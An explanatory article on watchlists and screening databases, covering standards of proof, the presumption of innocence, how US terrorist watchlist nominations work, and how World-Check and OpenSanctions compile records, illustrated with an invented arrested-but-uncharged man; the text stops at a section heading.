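# Watchlists and network analysis of "persons of interest": privacy, the presumption of innocence and people arrested but not convicted

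## What watchlists are and how an arrest differs from a conviction

A watchlist is a list of people an organisation checks for so that it can turn them away, search, question or monitor them. Governments keep watchlists of terrorism suspects and of people under sanctions. Police forces keep files on people they think worth knowing about, and banks check their customers against lists that data companies sell. Some people on these lists have served long prison sentences, and some hold public office or are married to someone who does. Most of the debate is about those who have been arrested but not convicted.

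Martin Osei, an invented example, is a 29-year-old electrician in an American city. One night in March he accepts a lift home from a colleague. Police stop the car for speeding, find cocaine under a seat and arrest all three people inside. Osei says he knew nothing about it. The police release him the next morning, and no prosecutor ever charges him.

The arrest goes into the police force's records, and probably into a state or national database. If detectives think the driver is a dealer, they may also enter Osei in an intelligence file as one of the driver's contacts. If a local paper prints the three names, a data company may add him to a database that banks consult. Officials would not normally put him on a terrorist watchlist or a sanctions list for this kind of arrest.

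The case outcome is how an arrest ended: no charge, a dropped charge, an acquittal or a conviction. Osei's outcome is "no charge", though a record of his arrest may not show it. A link is a recorded connection between two people, such as a shared arrest, address or company, or a phone call. Osei now has links to the driver and the second passenger. Screening means checking customers, travellers or job applicants against a watchlist, as a bank does when Osei asks to open an account.

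"Person of interest" is a phrase police and reporters might use for anyone recorded because of a possible risk. It implies no guilt and has no legal meaning. According to the American Journalism Review, nobody has ever formally defined it, and the manual for US federal prosecutors uses "suspect", "subject" and "target" but not "person of interest". The label can still do damage. FindLaw's *Why Police and the FBI Should Be Wary* describes a man named Lutner who volunteered for an interview and convinced the police that he was innocent, and warns that the stigma may outlast such a clearance.

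### Five kinds of list

Governments and international bodies publish sanctions lists to cut people off from money and travel. The *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, name people and companies acting for targeted countries, along with terrorists and drug traffickers. The Treasury blocks their assets, and Americans generally may not deal with them. A UN Security Council committee lists people connected with Islamic State and al-Qaida, who then face an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo, according to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. Neither kind of listing requires a criminal court to rule first. In Malta, for example, the Sanctions Monitoring Board proposes a name to the UN committee once it has a report from law enforcement or intelligence authorities, according to its *Designations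 by the Security Council Committee*.

Security agencies use terrorist watchlists and mostly keep the names on them secret. The American watchlist, which the FBI administers with other agencies, covers people known or reasonably suspected to be involved in terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) lists airline screeners, border officers and visa officials among the watchlist's users.

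Police use intelligence lists to help solve crimes and to keep track of people they think may commit them. The lists draw partly on arrest records. In about 2012, according to the legal scholar Liz Campbell's *Criminal Labels, the European Convention on Human Rights*, the Police National Computer held details of every arrest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The police kept these records because an old arrest might provide a lead in a new case.

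Lists of politically exposed persons differ in that the people on them need not be under suspicion. A politically exposed person is someone who holds or has held a prominent public function. Such people have more opportunity than most to take bribes and launder the proceeds, so banks check them more closely. The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. For foreign office-holders, *Recommendation 12*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires banks to obtain approval from senior management, establish where the customer's wealth came from and monitor the account more closely. FATF's *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* describes these measures as preventive and warns against reading them as a sign that all such people are involved in crime. It also extends the measures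 to family members and close associates.

Governments generally do not give banks a list of names for this purpose. Money Laundering Bulletin's *What the papers say* reported that official lists of domestic office-holders were "firmly off the agenda" at FATF, though a list of the relevant posts was thought feasible. Banks therefore have to work out for themselves who counts, and many buy that information.

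Banks usually buy a commercial database that combines these sources. World-Check is the best-known product, and OpenSanctions, which is free for non-commercial use, publishes an unusually open account of how its database works. It takes in sanctions lists, political office-holders, criminal watchlists and registers of companies barred from public contracts, and links the people and companies in a network. A politician's relatives can be included too. The company uses "entity of interest" for anyone included for a reason other than sanctions, and says that the term does not imply wrongdoing. Each record also carries a mark that separates people whom a source targeted from those added as context. But OpenSanctions advises customers against relying on that mark when they choose whom to screen, and recommends its risk categories instead. Whether a bank notices why a person is in the database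 therefore depends on how it sets up its software.

### The ladder of evidence

Osei's arrest was lawful, but it is weak evidence that he did anything, because of the steps the law requires between an accusation and a sentence. As a general principle in the United States, the more severely the government interferes with someone's liberty, the more evidence it needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026).

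The lowest step is an allegation. Anyone can make one, including an angry neighbour or an anonymous caller, and it has to meet no standard. Police may write it down and make inquiries, but they may not stop somebody on a hunch alone. In one case, an airport officer noticed two travellers with similar bags standing apart in a line and glancing at each other, and thought they were hiding that they were together. The Supreme Court ruled that this was too little to justify stopping them, even though the stop had turned up cocaine.

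Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that the officer can state. It permits a brief stop and a pat-down of outer clothing for a weapon. The officer decides on the spot, and a judge reviews the decision only if the case gets to court. Since nobody charged Osei, a judge will probably never consider whether the police had grounds to stop the car or arrest him.

Probable cause permits an arrest or a search. A police officer decides whether it exists when making an arrest on the street, and a judge decides when police apply for a warrant. The standard is a "fair probability" or "substantial chance" of criminal activity in light of all the circumstances, which can be lower than "more likely than not." Osei's story follows a real case in which an officer found cocaine in a car with three people in it and arrested all three. The Supreme Court upheld the arrests because, without evidence pointing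 to one person in particular, an officer could reasonably conclude that any of them possessed the drug, alone or together. If the cocaine in Osei's case belonged to the driver alone, the police lawfully arrested two innocent people that night. English police can make an arrest on a lower standard, reasonable suspicion, as Campbell notes.

A charge is a formal accusation, and prosecutors usually decide whether to bring one. In England they may do so only if they see "a realistic prospect of conviction". In American federal felony cases a grand jury, a panel of citizens, must find probable cause, the same standard as for an arrest. A person who is charged must appear in court to answer, and a judge may impose bail conditions or order detention until trial. An arrest may lead to no charge because the evidence was thin, a witness refused to cooperate, the suspect frightened a witness off, or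 the arrest amounted to police harassment. Campbell points out that these very different cases all leave the same kind of record.

Conviction requires the highest standard of proof. A jury, or a judge sitting without one, must find every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. This doesn't require absolute certainty, but courts have described it as being "firmly convinced", and a juror who sees a real possibility that the defendant is not guilty should acquit. Only a conviction permits punishment. The standard is this high because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than letting some guilty people go free. An acquittal therefore means that the prosecution failed to prove its case, and some acquitted people did commit the crime.

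The law attaches no numbers to these steps, and the Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, published in *Judicature* in 2016, still reports a survey that asked judges for percentages. 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, completed it between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard | Judges' average | Standard deviation (spread of answers) |
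|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% | 22.5 points |
| Probable cause | 49.7% | 16.6 points |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

The judges broadly agreed about what a conviction requires but disagreed widely about what justifies a stop, so they could reach different conclusions about whether the same stop was lawful. The results call for some caution because the researchers surveyed whichever judges attended certain training conferences. The figures are also minimum thresholds, so they do not show that half of all arrested people are guilty. An arrest can rest on far more evidence than the law requires.

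Watchlists have no single standard of proof. American officials use reasonable suspicion for the terrorist list, banks need no suspicion to treat someone as politically exposed, and a commercial database may list both a convicted fraudster and a minister's daughter. A defender of wide lists can argue that the proof should match the intrusion, and that a few extra questions at a bank are a small intrusion. That seems partly right, but a street stop is over in minutes, while an entry on a list can last for years and reach organisations that know nothing about the original evidence.

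### Two senses of the presumption of innocence

Nearly everyone accepts that the law presumes people innocent until a court convicts them. Pamela Ferguson observes in *The Presumption of Innocence and Its Role in the Criminal Process* that people agree much less about what this means. Two readings matter for watchlists.

On the narrow reading, the presumption of innocence is a rule that binds judges and juries in criminal trials. The prosecution must prove the charge, the defendant need not prove anything, and any reasonable doubt leads to acquittal. American courts take roughly this view, under which the presumption does not apply to what a bank, an employer or a border officer does with an arrest record.

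On the wide reading, state officials should not treat anyone as guilty whom no court has convicted. European human rights law accepts part of this. According to *Presumption of innocence*, a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the presumption also protects people after an acquittal or a discontinued prosecution from authorities who would treat them as though they were in fact guilty. But it does not normally apply if no criminal charge is brought. Because the evidence never supported a charge against Osei, the presumption may protect him less than a man who was tried but not convicted. He may still be able to rely on the right to privacy, and the court uses its own definition of "charge", which does not always match police records.

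Politicians also use the presumption of innocence in both senses. Time reported that during the 2018 US Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, defended Kavanaugh as innocent until proven guilty. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, replied that the hearings were not a lawsuit and the rule was irrelevant. McConnell was using the wide sense, which extends beyond the courts, and Schumer the narrow one.

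In *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, the philosopher Antony Duff (2013) gives the case for both the narrow and the wide reading of the presumption of innocence. The narrow reading is clear, and people can hold the state to it as a firm right. If the presumption is stretched to cover every unfair treatment, it may become empty rhetoric. In favour of the wide reading, the state also uses its power against suspects outside trials, and it would be odd if the values behind the presumption applied only in court. Duff himself argues that there are several presumptions, for different settings. The English test for bringing a charge reflects one of them, since it protects people from having to stand trial on weak evidence.

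The hardest objection to the wide reading comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, whom Duff discusses. Laudan argues that a "not guilty" verdict shows only that the prosecution failed to meet a very high standard of proof, and that it should not oblige anyone to act as if the suspicion had vanished. He would have courts choose among four verdicts: guilty, probably guilty, probably innocent and innocent. On this view, a list could reasonably carry people as suspects after their cases ended. Duff concedes that being a suspect or a defendant qualifies the presumption. But he argues that those roles end with a verdict or a decision to drop the case, and that an open-ended status of "continuing suspect" would destroy the modest trust that citizens owe each other. This is a moral argument, and a reader who cares more about preventing crime may not accept it, but it does show that a permanent arrest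 record is distinctive because nothing ends the suspicion.

Campbell takes a position between the two readings, based on what an entry on a list expresses. In her view, an arrest record states the fact that the police intervened, and keeping it does not declare anyone guilty, even if the person feels branded. Some watchlists go further. Britain used to keep a register of care workers considered unfit to work with vulnerable adults, and officials added people to it after finding misconduct on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. Campbell considers this a declaration of guilt without a trial, which breached the presumption of innocence as she understands it. She would require at least "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the civil and criminal ones, for the state to label someone a criminal outside a criminal court.

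The entry "arrested in March, no charge" raises different questions depending on how the presumption of innocence is read. On the narrow reading, the entry does not violate the presumption, so Osei has to argue from privacy, accuracy or fair procedure. On the wide reading, he has a complaint as soon as an official treats him worse because of the arrest, and the official must justify doing so. Duff suggests that airport security that searches everyone is fairly easy to defend because it singles nobody out, but that precautions aimed at a selected group need more justification. Duff does not think it is enough to show that the group is more dangerous on average. Supporters of wide lists tend to think that it is enough, or nearly so, if the burden is light.

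## How people enter government terrorist watchlists

The American terrorist watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset, lists people whom officials suspect of involvement in terrorism, and officials can add a name without a court's approval. The FBI administers it through the Threat Screening Center, which a presidential directive created in 2003 in response to the attacks of September 2001. Before then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016), federal agencies kept many separate lists and did not necessarily share or compare them.

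### The route of a nomination

Suppose an FBI agent learns, some months after Martin Osei's arrest, that the driver of the car has been sending money to a foreign group that the United States has designated as terrorist. The agent proposes adding the driver to the watchlist, a step officials call a nomination. Other nominations start with intelligence agencies, embassies and consulates, or foreign governments that have agreed to share information.

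An FBI unit checks the proposal first. Because the money went abroad, the FBI then sends it to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database called the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). TIDE holds the driver's identifying details and the evidence against the driver. The Congressional Research Service reported that TIDE contained about 1.1 million people in late 2013 and about 2.5 million identities by October 2020, and that fewer than 1% of the later total were American citizens or permanent residents. If the case had no foreign connection, the FBI would send the name straight to the Threat Screening Center instead of to TIDE. Only the FBI may nominate people for purely domestic terrorism.

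Analysts at the Threat Screening Center make the final decision, and every official in this chain works for the executive branch. The driver gets no notice or hearing, because the government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is listed. The reason, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit office, is that disclosure could expose sources and methods and prompt a suspect to destroy evidence or change behaviour.

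The finished record contains the driver's identifiers but none of the evidence, which stays in the classified files. This makes it safe to distribute widely, but an officer who finds the driver's name cannot tell from the record whether the FBI suspects a bomb plot or a bank transfer.

Watchlist entries reach the agencies that use them within seconds. The Transportation Security Administration checks airline passengers against its portion of the list, and Customs and Border Protection checks arriving travellers against nearly all of it. Consular officers consult the list before issuing visas and passports, immigration officials before granting benefits, and the military before letting people onto bases. Some foreign governments and private organisations also receive watchlist information.

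Local police see the list through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that officers query at traffic stops. If the driver appears to match someone on the list, the officer may get a message to approach with caution and telephone the Threat Screening Center, whose staff work out whether the driver is the listed person. The FBI tells officers not to reveal the listing. Whatever the officer learns can be added to that person's record.

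That last step often fails. In interviews for GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), 12 of 26 law enforcement agencies in four states said their officers did not consistently report these encounters. The sample is small, and GAO did not choose it to represent the country. An unreported stop could have cleared someone or confirmed a suspicion.

### The two tests

A nomination must include enough information to distinguish the person from others. In 2016 the minimum was a surname and one other item, such as a first name or date of birth, which is very little for anyone with a common name. The government introduced another kind of identifying data in 2023 and applied it to the whole list in 2024, but has not said what it is, according to *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, a critical commentary published in 2025 by Just Security, a national security law site.

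The nomination must also show reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, which includes preparing for it or helping someone else commit it. Analysts may draw rational inferences from the facts, but they may not list anyone solely because of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion or constitutionally protected speech. The driver's bank transfers would probably meet this standard because they are specific facts about material help to a terrorist group.

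Courts also use the term "reasonable suspicion" for street stops, but its meaning is broader in watchlisting. A police officer needs reason to think that a crime is happening or about to happen, whereas a watchlist analyst can rely on conduct from years ago. The officer may also have to defend the stop in court, with the other side present, but the analyst's reviewers see only the government's file.

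Two subsets of the list have stricter tests because being on them has more serious consequences. To be put on the No Fly List, a person must also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the American homeland or a US government facility abroad, or of committing a violent terrorist act that he or she is capable of carrying out. The additional test for the Selectee List is secret; people on it are searched more thoroughly at the airport. In 2014 the FBI said the whole watchlist had about 800,000 people, including roughly 64,000 on the No Fly List and 24,000 on the Selectee List.

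Everyone else who meets the basic standard goes on the Expanded Selectee List if the record has a full name and date of birth. GAO found that people on this list may face the same treatment at the airport as selectees, which in practice removes much of the difference between the basic standard and the stricter one for selectees.

The table follows GAO's account of how the subsets affect "US persons", meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

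| Subset | Test | Examples of consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion and a specific threat of violence | Cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion and further secret criteria | Enhanced airport screening; sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | May be the same as for the Selectee List |
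| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | A connection to a known or suspected terrorist, without reasonable suspicion | Citizens may lose access to faster airport screening; permanent residents may face closer immigration checks |

Being listed can affect more than air travel. Agencies also consult the watchlist when they decide on security clearances and transport workers' credentials, and when they run background checks for firearms and explosives. Several listed people have alleged that banks froze their accounts.

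### Associates who do not meet the standard

The table's last row could apply to Osei. He gave no money and knows nothing about the foreign group, so nobody could reasonably suspect him of terrorism. But he worked with the driver and rode in the driver's car, and the two were arrested together. If officials treated that as a connection to a suspected terrorist, they could record him as an exception.

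GAO publicly describes people in this category only as "connected to or associated with" known or suspected terrorists, without saying how close the connection must be. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has campaigned and sued over the list, based its account of the rules on a leaked government manual. The ACLU's summary, *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance*, objects that the association may be wholly innocent.

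A defender would answer that an exception does Osei little harm. As a citizen he could still fly, and he might only have to join the slower queue and take his laptop out of his bag. The government exports the category mainly to the Departments of Homeland Security and State for immigration and visa screening, where officials have an obvious reason to question a suspect's relatives and contacts. The argument is reasonable for a visa applicant with a brother in a terrorist group. It is weaker for a colleague who accepted a lift, and weaker still for a permanent resident, whose application for citizenship may depend on how officials interpret the connection.

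### Arrests, acquittals and dropped charges

An ordinary arrest, such as one for drugs, does not put anyone on the terrorist watchlist, but an arrest for a crime related to terrorism is treated differently. The government divides listed people into known and suspected terrorists, and its definition of a known terrorist includes someone who has been arrested for, charged with or convicted of such a crime, so a person can meet it without a conviction. The Congressional Research Service took this wording from the FBI's published answers.

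The watchlist's official term "known terrorist" can apply to an unconvicted suspect as well as a convicted bomber, although criminal law distinguishes sharply between them. Arrests and charges by foreign governments also count. Some governments use terrorism laws against journalists and opposition politicians, and those arrests qualify as the definition is written. American analysts can discount them, and presumably sometimes do, but the definition does not require it.

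An acquittal does not automatically remove a person from a watchlist. Under the *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* (2013), the leaked manual, agencies could keep or newly nominate someone whom a court had acquitted, or whose charges it had dismissed, if the facts still supported reasonable suspicion. This rule follows Laudan's reasoning about "not guilty" verdicts.

A dropped charge works the same way, because removal depends on the agency's judgement rather than the outcome of the case. If an FBI investigation finds no connection to terrorism, the FBI is supposed to close it and ask the Threat Screening Center to remove the name. GAO lists other grounds for removal, such as evidence that turns out to be inaccurate or a person who cuts ties with a suspect. A prosecutor might drop a case because the defendant was innocent, which would give the FBI good reason to request removal, or to protect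 an informant, which would leave the suspicion as strong as before. The manual's approach is defensible in the second situation, but in the first it leaves an innocent person dependent on the agency that made the arrest to notice its mistake and act on it.

In a Harvard law journal article, Jerome Kahan (2017) describes the whole process as one that presumes guilt until somebody proves otherwise, and questions whether it is constitutional. That description is wrong on the narrow reading of the presumption of innocence, since the watchlist imposes no criminal penalty. But Kahan's point has some force for acquitted people in particular, because they can remain listed after going through the only procedure that could settle the accusation.

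### How many people, and how few rejections

The U.S. government does not publish a total. In December 2023, Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) cited a CBS investigation that put the number at about 2 million. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, put it at more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security. The figures may differ because one counts records and the other counts people, and somebody with several aliases may have several records. On either figure, the watchlist has grown since 2008, when it held about 400,000 people, and almost everyone on it is foreign.

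The available figures on rejections come from the government's answers in a lawsuit. Between the financial years 2009 and 2013, agencies made 1,558,710 nominations and the government rejected 14,183 of them, or about 0.9%.

Critics can fairly ask how much checking goes on if 99% of nominations succeed, but the figure is hard to interpret. Officials use "nomination" for any proposed change to a record, including a deletion, a downgrade or an extra date of birth, and they would have little reason to reject most of those. The total was also nearly twice the size of the whole watchlist in 2014, so a large share of the nominations were probably changes to existing records, or concerned people who soon came off the list. Weak proposals may also be filtered out before the final count. TIDE held some 300,000 more people in late 2013 than the watchlist held a year later, which suggests that a good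 deal of this filtering takes place. A proper assessment would need the rejection rate for new names alone, at each stage.

### The case for a low threshold, and the reply

The argument for listing people on modest evidence starts from two failures. By early 2000 the CIA knew that two of the future September 11 hijackers were al-Qaida associates, but it did not get them onto the State Department's list until late August 2001. By then both men were in the United States, and they were not on the list used for domestic flights.

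The second failure came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. The device failed to explode properly and passengers overpowered him. His father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. They put Abdulmutallab's name into TIDE, but it never reached the watchlist because analysts did not think the information met the standard. The father's worry about his son's extremism was correct, but it was not much evidence.

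In response, the government issued new guidance in 2010 that addressed weaknesses in nominations, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist Nominations and Screening Processes*. Officials also created the Expanded Selectee List so that airport staff would search people about whom less was known. The reasoning is that the two possible mistakes do unequal harm. If the government wrongly lists a harmless traveller, that person loses time and perhaps some dignity at the airport, but if it wrongly leaves off a bomber, several hundred people may die. A bag search should therefore require much less evidence than a prison sentence.

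Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, had reportedly been on the watchlist while the FBI was investigating him and was removed after it closed the case. Supporters of long retention can point out that critics of the watchlist ask for this kind of removal. But it isn't clear what keeping him on the list would have achieved, since he was not trying to board a plane and a listing did not by itself bar him from buying a gun.

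President Obama's review of the 2009 case found that agencies already had the information they needed but had failed to put it together. Lowering the threshold adds names but does not help analysts connect the information they already have. The Oversight Board later confirmed that the government gives new terrorism information priority over reviewing old entries that may no longer be accurate.

Just Security argues that the standard is so lax that it practically guarantees the listing of many people who pose no credible threat. It says the rule against using race or religion as the *sole* ground still permits a nomination that rests almost entirely on them, plus one other factor. It also cites an analysis of leaked watchlist data by the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, which found that almost all the names were Muslim. Names are a rough guide to religion,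 and a list aimed largely at al-Qaida and Islamic State would contain many such names even if every entry were sound. Still, the analysis shows that the burden of a low threshold falls mostly on people with Muslim names rather than on travellers in general.

The ACLU's *Trapped in a Black Box*, a study of the part of the list that police see, argues that the list grew because entry rules loosened and the FBI turned towards domestic intelligence, at a time when terrorism in the United States was low and declining. Defenders could say that it was low partly because of the watchlist. Neither side can settle this, because the government has never publicly shown how well the list works. In 2012 the GAO recommended routine assessments of the list's results, and critics were still asking for them in 2025. About a third of the listed Americans who complained in 2022 and 2023 came off the list, which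 suggests a problem with old or mistaken entries, although people who complain are not a random sample.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center became the Threat Screening Center. The new name alone is little evidence of a broader watchlist, but the government had widened its idea of terrorism the month before, when the State Department designated eight Latin American gangs and drug cartels, including Tren de Aragua and MS-13, as foreign terrorist organisations. The definition of a known terrorist includes people whom the government has formally identified as members of such organisations, so alleged gang members can now qualify.

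This makes it much easier for Osei's arrest to lead to a watchlist entry. If detectives came to believe that the driver sold cocaine for a designated cartel, the driver could be a terrorism suspect even if no money was sent abroad, and Osei could be a terrorism suspect's associate. The Department of Homeland Security said in September 2026 that its immigration agency, ICE, had arrested more than 2,150 known or suspected terrorists since January 2025. That label now covers a wider group, so comparisons with earlier years mean little.

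The evidence about protesters is thinner. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order calling antifa, a loose left-wing movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. American law has no domestic counterpart to the list of foreign terrorist organisations, so the order does not make a supporter a known terrorist, and the FBI would still need reasonable suspicion about the individual. The journalist Ken Klippenstein reported in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort* (February 2026) that a contractor was advertising for an analyst to join a "watchlisting team" supporting ICE, with duties that included nominating people and analysing watchlist data to identify "criminal actors and networks". The advertisement shows that ICE wanted more nominations, but not whom it meant to nominate.

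The department's spokesperson had told Klippenstein that it runs no database of "domestic terrorists". That may well be true, but it leaves the main question open, because the FBI runs the terrorist watchlist and handles all domestic nominations to it. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 over the revocation of traveller privileges may reveal more, but its claims are still allegations.

The evidence is firmer that arrests at protests have led to intelligence searches. The FBI has admitted that it improperly searched data collected under Section 702, a law for monitoring foreigners abroad, for information about people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021. These were searches, not watchlist entries. The Oversight Board helped expose such violations because its members can see classified material. President Trump dismissed its Democratic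 members in January 2025, days after it published its watchlist report, and by April 2026 it had one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

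## How commercial screening databases are compiled

Martin Osei will probably never find out whether officials have recorded him as a terrorism suspect's associate. He is more likely to encounter a watchlist when he applies for a business bank account. The companies that compile banks' screening databases decide for themselves which arrests to include.

### Why banks buy them

FATF's standards require banks to know who their customers are and why they want an account, and governments write those standards into law. The European Union has gone further than most. Its fourth anti-money-laundering directive introduced checks of "reports in reputable newspapers" and its fifth asked for automation, according to *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026).

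Banks can pay heavily for missing a risky customer. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities about $1.9 billion, partly because Mexican drug traffickers had laundered money through its accounts. Regulators usually don't fine banks for turning away an innocent customer, and the bank loses only the small profit on one account.

Few banks could follow hundreds of sanctions lists and the world's press on their own. Searching a purchased database also leaves a record that the bank can show its regulator.

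### How World-Check makes a record

David Leppan founded World-Check in 2000 with early backing from Swiss banks, and sold it to Thomson Reuters in 2011. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) now owns it and runs it through its subsidiary Refinitiv. More than 10,000 organisations subscribe. In its marketing, LSEG has given the number of records as over four million and as over five million, while Leppan, now a critic of the product, told finews.asia that there were more than six million.

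LSEG employs more than 470 researchers, who together read over 65 languages. They work from public material: sanctions lists, police and regulators' lists, court records, company filings and news reports. They cannot take allegations from blogs, tabloids or Wikipedia, but they can use these sources for details such as a date of birth. When several sources mention the same person, the researchers combine the information into one record.

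Each World-Check record has a category, such as "political individual", and may have tags for any of 67 kinds of problem, from money laundering to wildlife crime. A record can also hold a person's aliases, passport numbers, jobs and companies, and a "linked to" field lists other people. Researchers at Northeastern University have used World-Check as one source for a data set of criminal networks. Customers can search the database one name at a time or run their own customer list against it.

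Sanctions account for under 1% of the content. In LSEG's breakdown, politically exposed persons make up 44%, people and firms on regulators' lists 18%, and those on law enforcement lists 12%. The remaining quarter only roughly indicates how many people are included because of news reports, since a record can belong to several groups.

LSEG adds more than 50,000 records a month and reviews about 170,000. At that rate, reviewing five million records once would take nearly two and a half years. Some records are no doubt reviewed more often, so others wait longer.

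### The grounds for listing

Under LSEG's *World-Check Privacy Statement* (2025), a person can be included because of sanctions, prominent public office, a close tie to an office-holder, a ban on running companies, or an appearance on an official list connected with money laundering or terrorism. LSEG also includes people who have been "accused, investigated, arrested, charged, or convicted" of a predicate offence, meaning a crime that can produce money to launder, and people merely suspected of one.

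Drug trafficking is such a crime, so if a local newspaper named Osei as one of three people arrested on suspicion of dealing cocaine, he would meet LSEG's published criteria, though a researcher might leave him out as too minor. KYC360, a compliance company that offers World-Check to its own customers, says researchers aim to verify media allegations against other sources. But a second source would confirm only the arrest, which is not in dispute.

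There is a good case for including people before conviction. A fraud trial may come years after the arrest, and a bank that waited for the verdict could move the proceeds in the meantime. In some countries a well-connected official will never face a court, so a newspaper investigation may be the only public record of a bribe. LSEG argues that sanctions lists and lists of politicians are too limited for a proper check. The case is strongest for large frauds and corruption, and weakest for someone arrested as a passenger in a car.

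LSEG states in its brochure that it always makes clear whether a person was convicted or only accused, questioned or arrested. Its category rules partly support this, since it reserves the financial crime category for people who pleaded guilty or were found guilty in court. Customers can also choose which pre-conviction offences to screen for. Like OpenSanctions' mark for targeted people, the distinction helps Osei only if the bank uses it.

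European data protection law requires a legal ground for holding this data. For ordinary details, LSEG relies on "legitimate interests", which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh its own reasons. LSEG made this assessment itself and concluded that they do not, citing the strong public interest in stopping financial crime. For alleged offences, it says that applicable law authorises the processing.

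LSEG does not tell people that it has listed them because, it says, public sources rarely include reliable contact details. It says customers must inform anyone they want to search for, though its 2023 brochure only encouraged them to do so. Being told about a search would not tell Osei what it found.

The privacy statement also says that inclusion does not suggest involvement in any crime. This is plainly right for a minister's husband but harder to accept for someone listed only because of an arrest. LSEG describes the database to customers as intelligence on "heightened-risk individuals and entities", which doesn't strictly contradict the privacy statement, because a person can be a higher risk without being guilty. LSEG also advises customers to assume that the person denies any allegation, but banks still pay for the database to find people who may pose a risk.

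### How long a record lasts

| Reason for the record | When LSEG deletes it |
|---|---|
| Sanctions | 20 years after removal from the sanctions list |
| Police, regulator's or other official list | 20 years after listing, if still listed |
| Politically exposed person, relative or associate | 10 years after the office-holder's last post, with exceptions |
| Press report of an accusation, investigation, arrest or charge | 7 years if nothing further happens |
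| Press report of a conviction, sentence under 48 months | 10 years |
| Press report of a conviction, sentence over 48 months | 20 years |

Osei could therefore stay in the database for seven years, only three years less than a man who served three years for fraud. The seven-year rule depends on news of "further development". Newspapers often report an arrest but seldom report that nothing came of it, so when no further news appears, a researcher can't tell whether the arrest was a mistake or the investigation is slow.

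In its *Profile Deletions Criteria* (2018), Thomson Reuters undertook to delete a profile when a court acquitted the person, unless the company held other relevant information, and said it might do so when prosecutors dropped the charges. LSEG's later table covers neither outcome. LSEG may still delete such records, and anyone can ask for a correction, but they first have to know that the record exists.

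### Politicians and their relatives

FATF's definition of a politically exposed person excludes "middle-ranking or more junior individuals". World-Check starts from that definition and adds wider ones from national laws and banking bodies. Its subcategories include local government, relatives, close associates and the associates' companies.

Screening databases include officials' relatives because a corrupt minister may hide a bribe by putting the money in a daughter's name, and a bank that checked only the minister would miss it. The difficulty is deciding how far to extend this reasoning. *World-Check*, a 2017 article by the lawyer Michael Patrick, cites reports that the database of that name had listed a British royal baby, Maud Windsor, when she was nine months old. Her father, a son of Prince Michael of Kent, was then 43rd in line to the throne.

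In April 2026 Refinitiv settled a claim just before trial by agreeing to remove the profiles of Serbian politicians' grandchildren, according to the *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) on the media law blog Inforrm. No judge ruled on whether the listings were lawful.

Former office-holders also stay listed for a long time. EU law treats people as politically exposed for at least 12 months after they leave office, but World-Check usually does so for ten years. LSEG's reason is that ex-ministers often keep their influence, and some countries treat the status as permanent. Customers can set their own expiry rules.

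### OpenSanctions, where the sources are public

OpenSanctions began in 2015 as a free database for journalists investigating financial crime, and now sells licences to banks' software suppliers. Anyone can look up an entry on its website and see which source supplied each fact. A person listed by OFAC, the EU and the UN has one profile, which keeps each authority's information separate.

On 1 October 2026 the full OpenSanctions database held 4,086,534 entities from 467 sources, of which 1,132,843 were people. The rest included companies, ships, government posts and more than 200,000 securities. OpenSanctions groups its sources into collections, including one for politically exposed persons and another for warrants and criminal entities, and advises customers to search only the collections they need. A bank could therefore check for sanctions alone without seeing records of arrests.

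The UN's sanctions list supplies 1,407 entities, while a source on French mayors supplies 68,720 and one on Spanish mayors and councillors 94,367. Poland's police list of wanted persons supplies 54,056, and Interpol's red notices, which ask police abroad to find and provisionally arrest someone, supply 6,367. A red notice may concern an escaped convict or a suspect awaiting trial, so even an official list can include both convicted and unconvicted people.

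OpenSanctions relies mostly on official lists, so a newspaper report of Osei's arrest would not normally put him in its database. World-Check uses press reports, which lets it catch people whom no authority has listed but also exposes far more people to a single unproved report. OpenSanctions has some weak sources too. It has taken most of its data on politicians from Wikidata, which volunteers edit.

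### How lists copy one another

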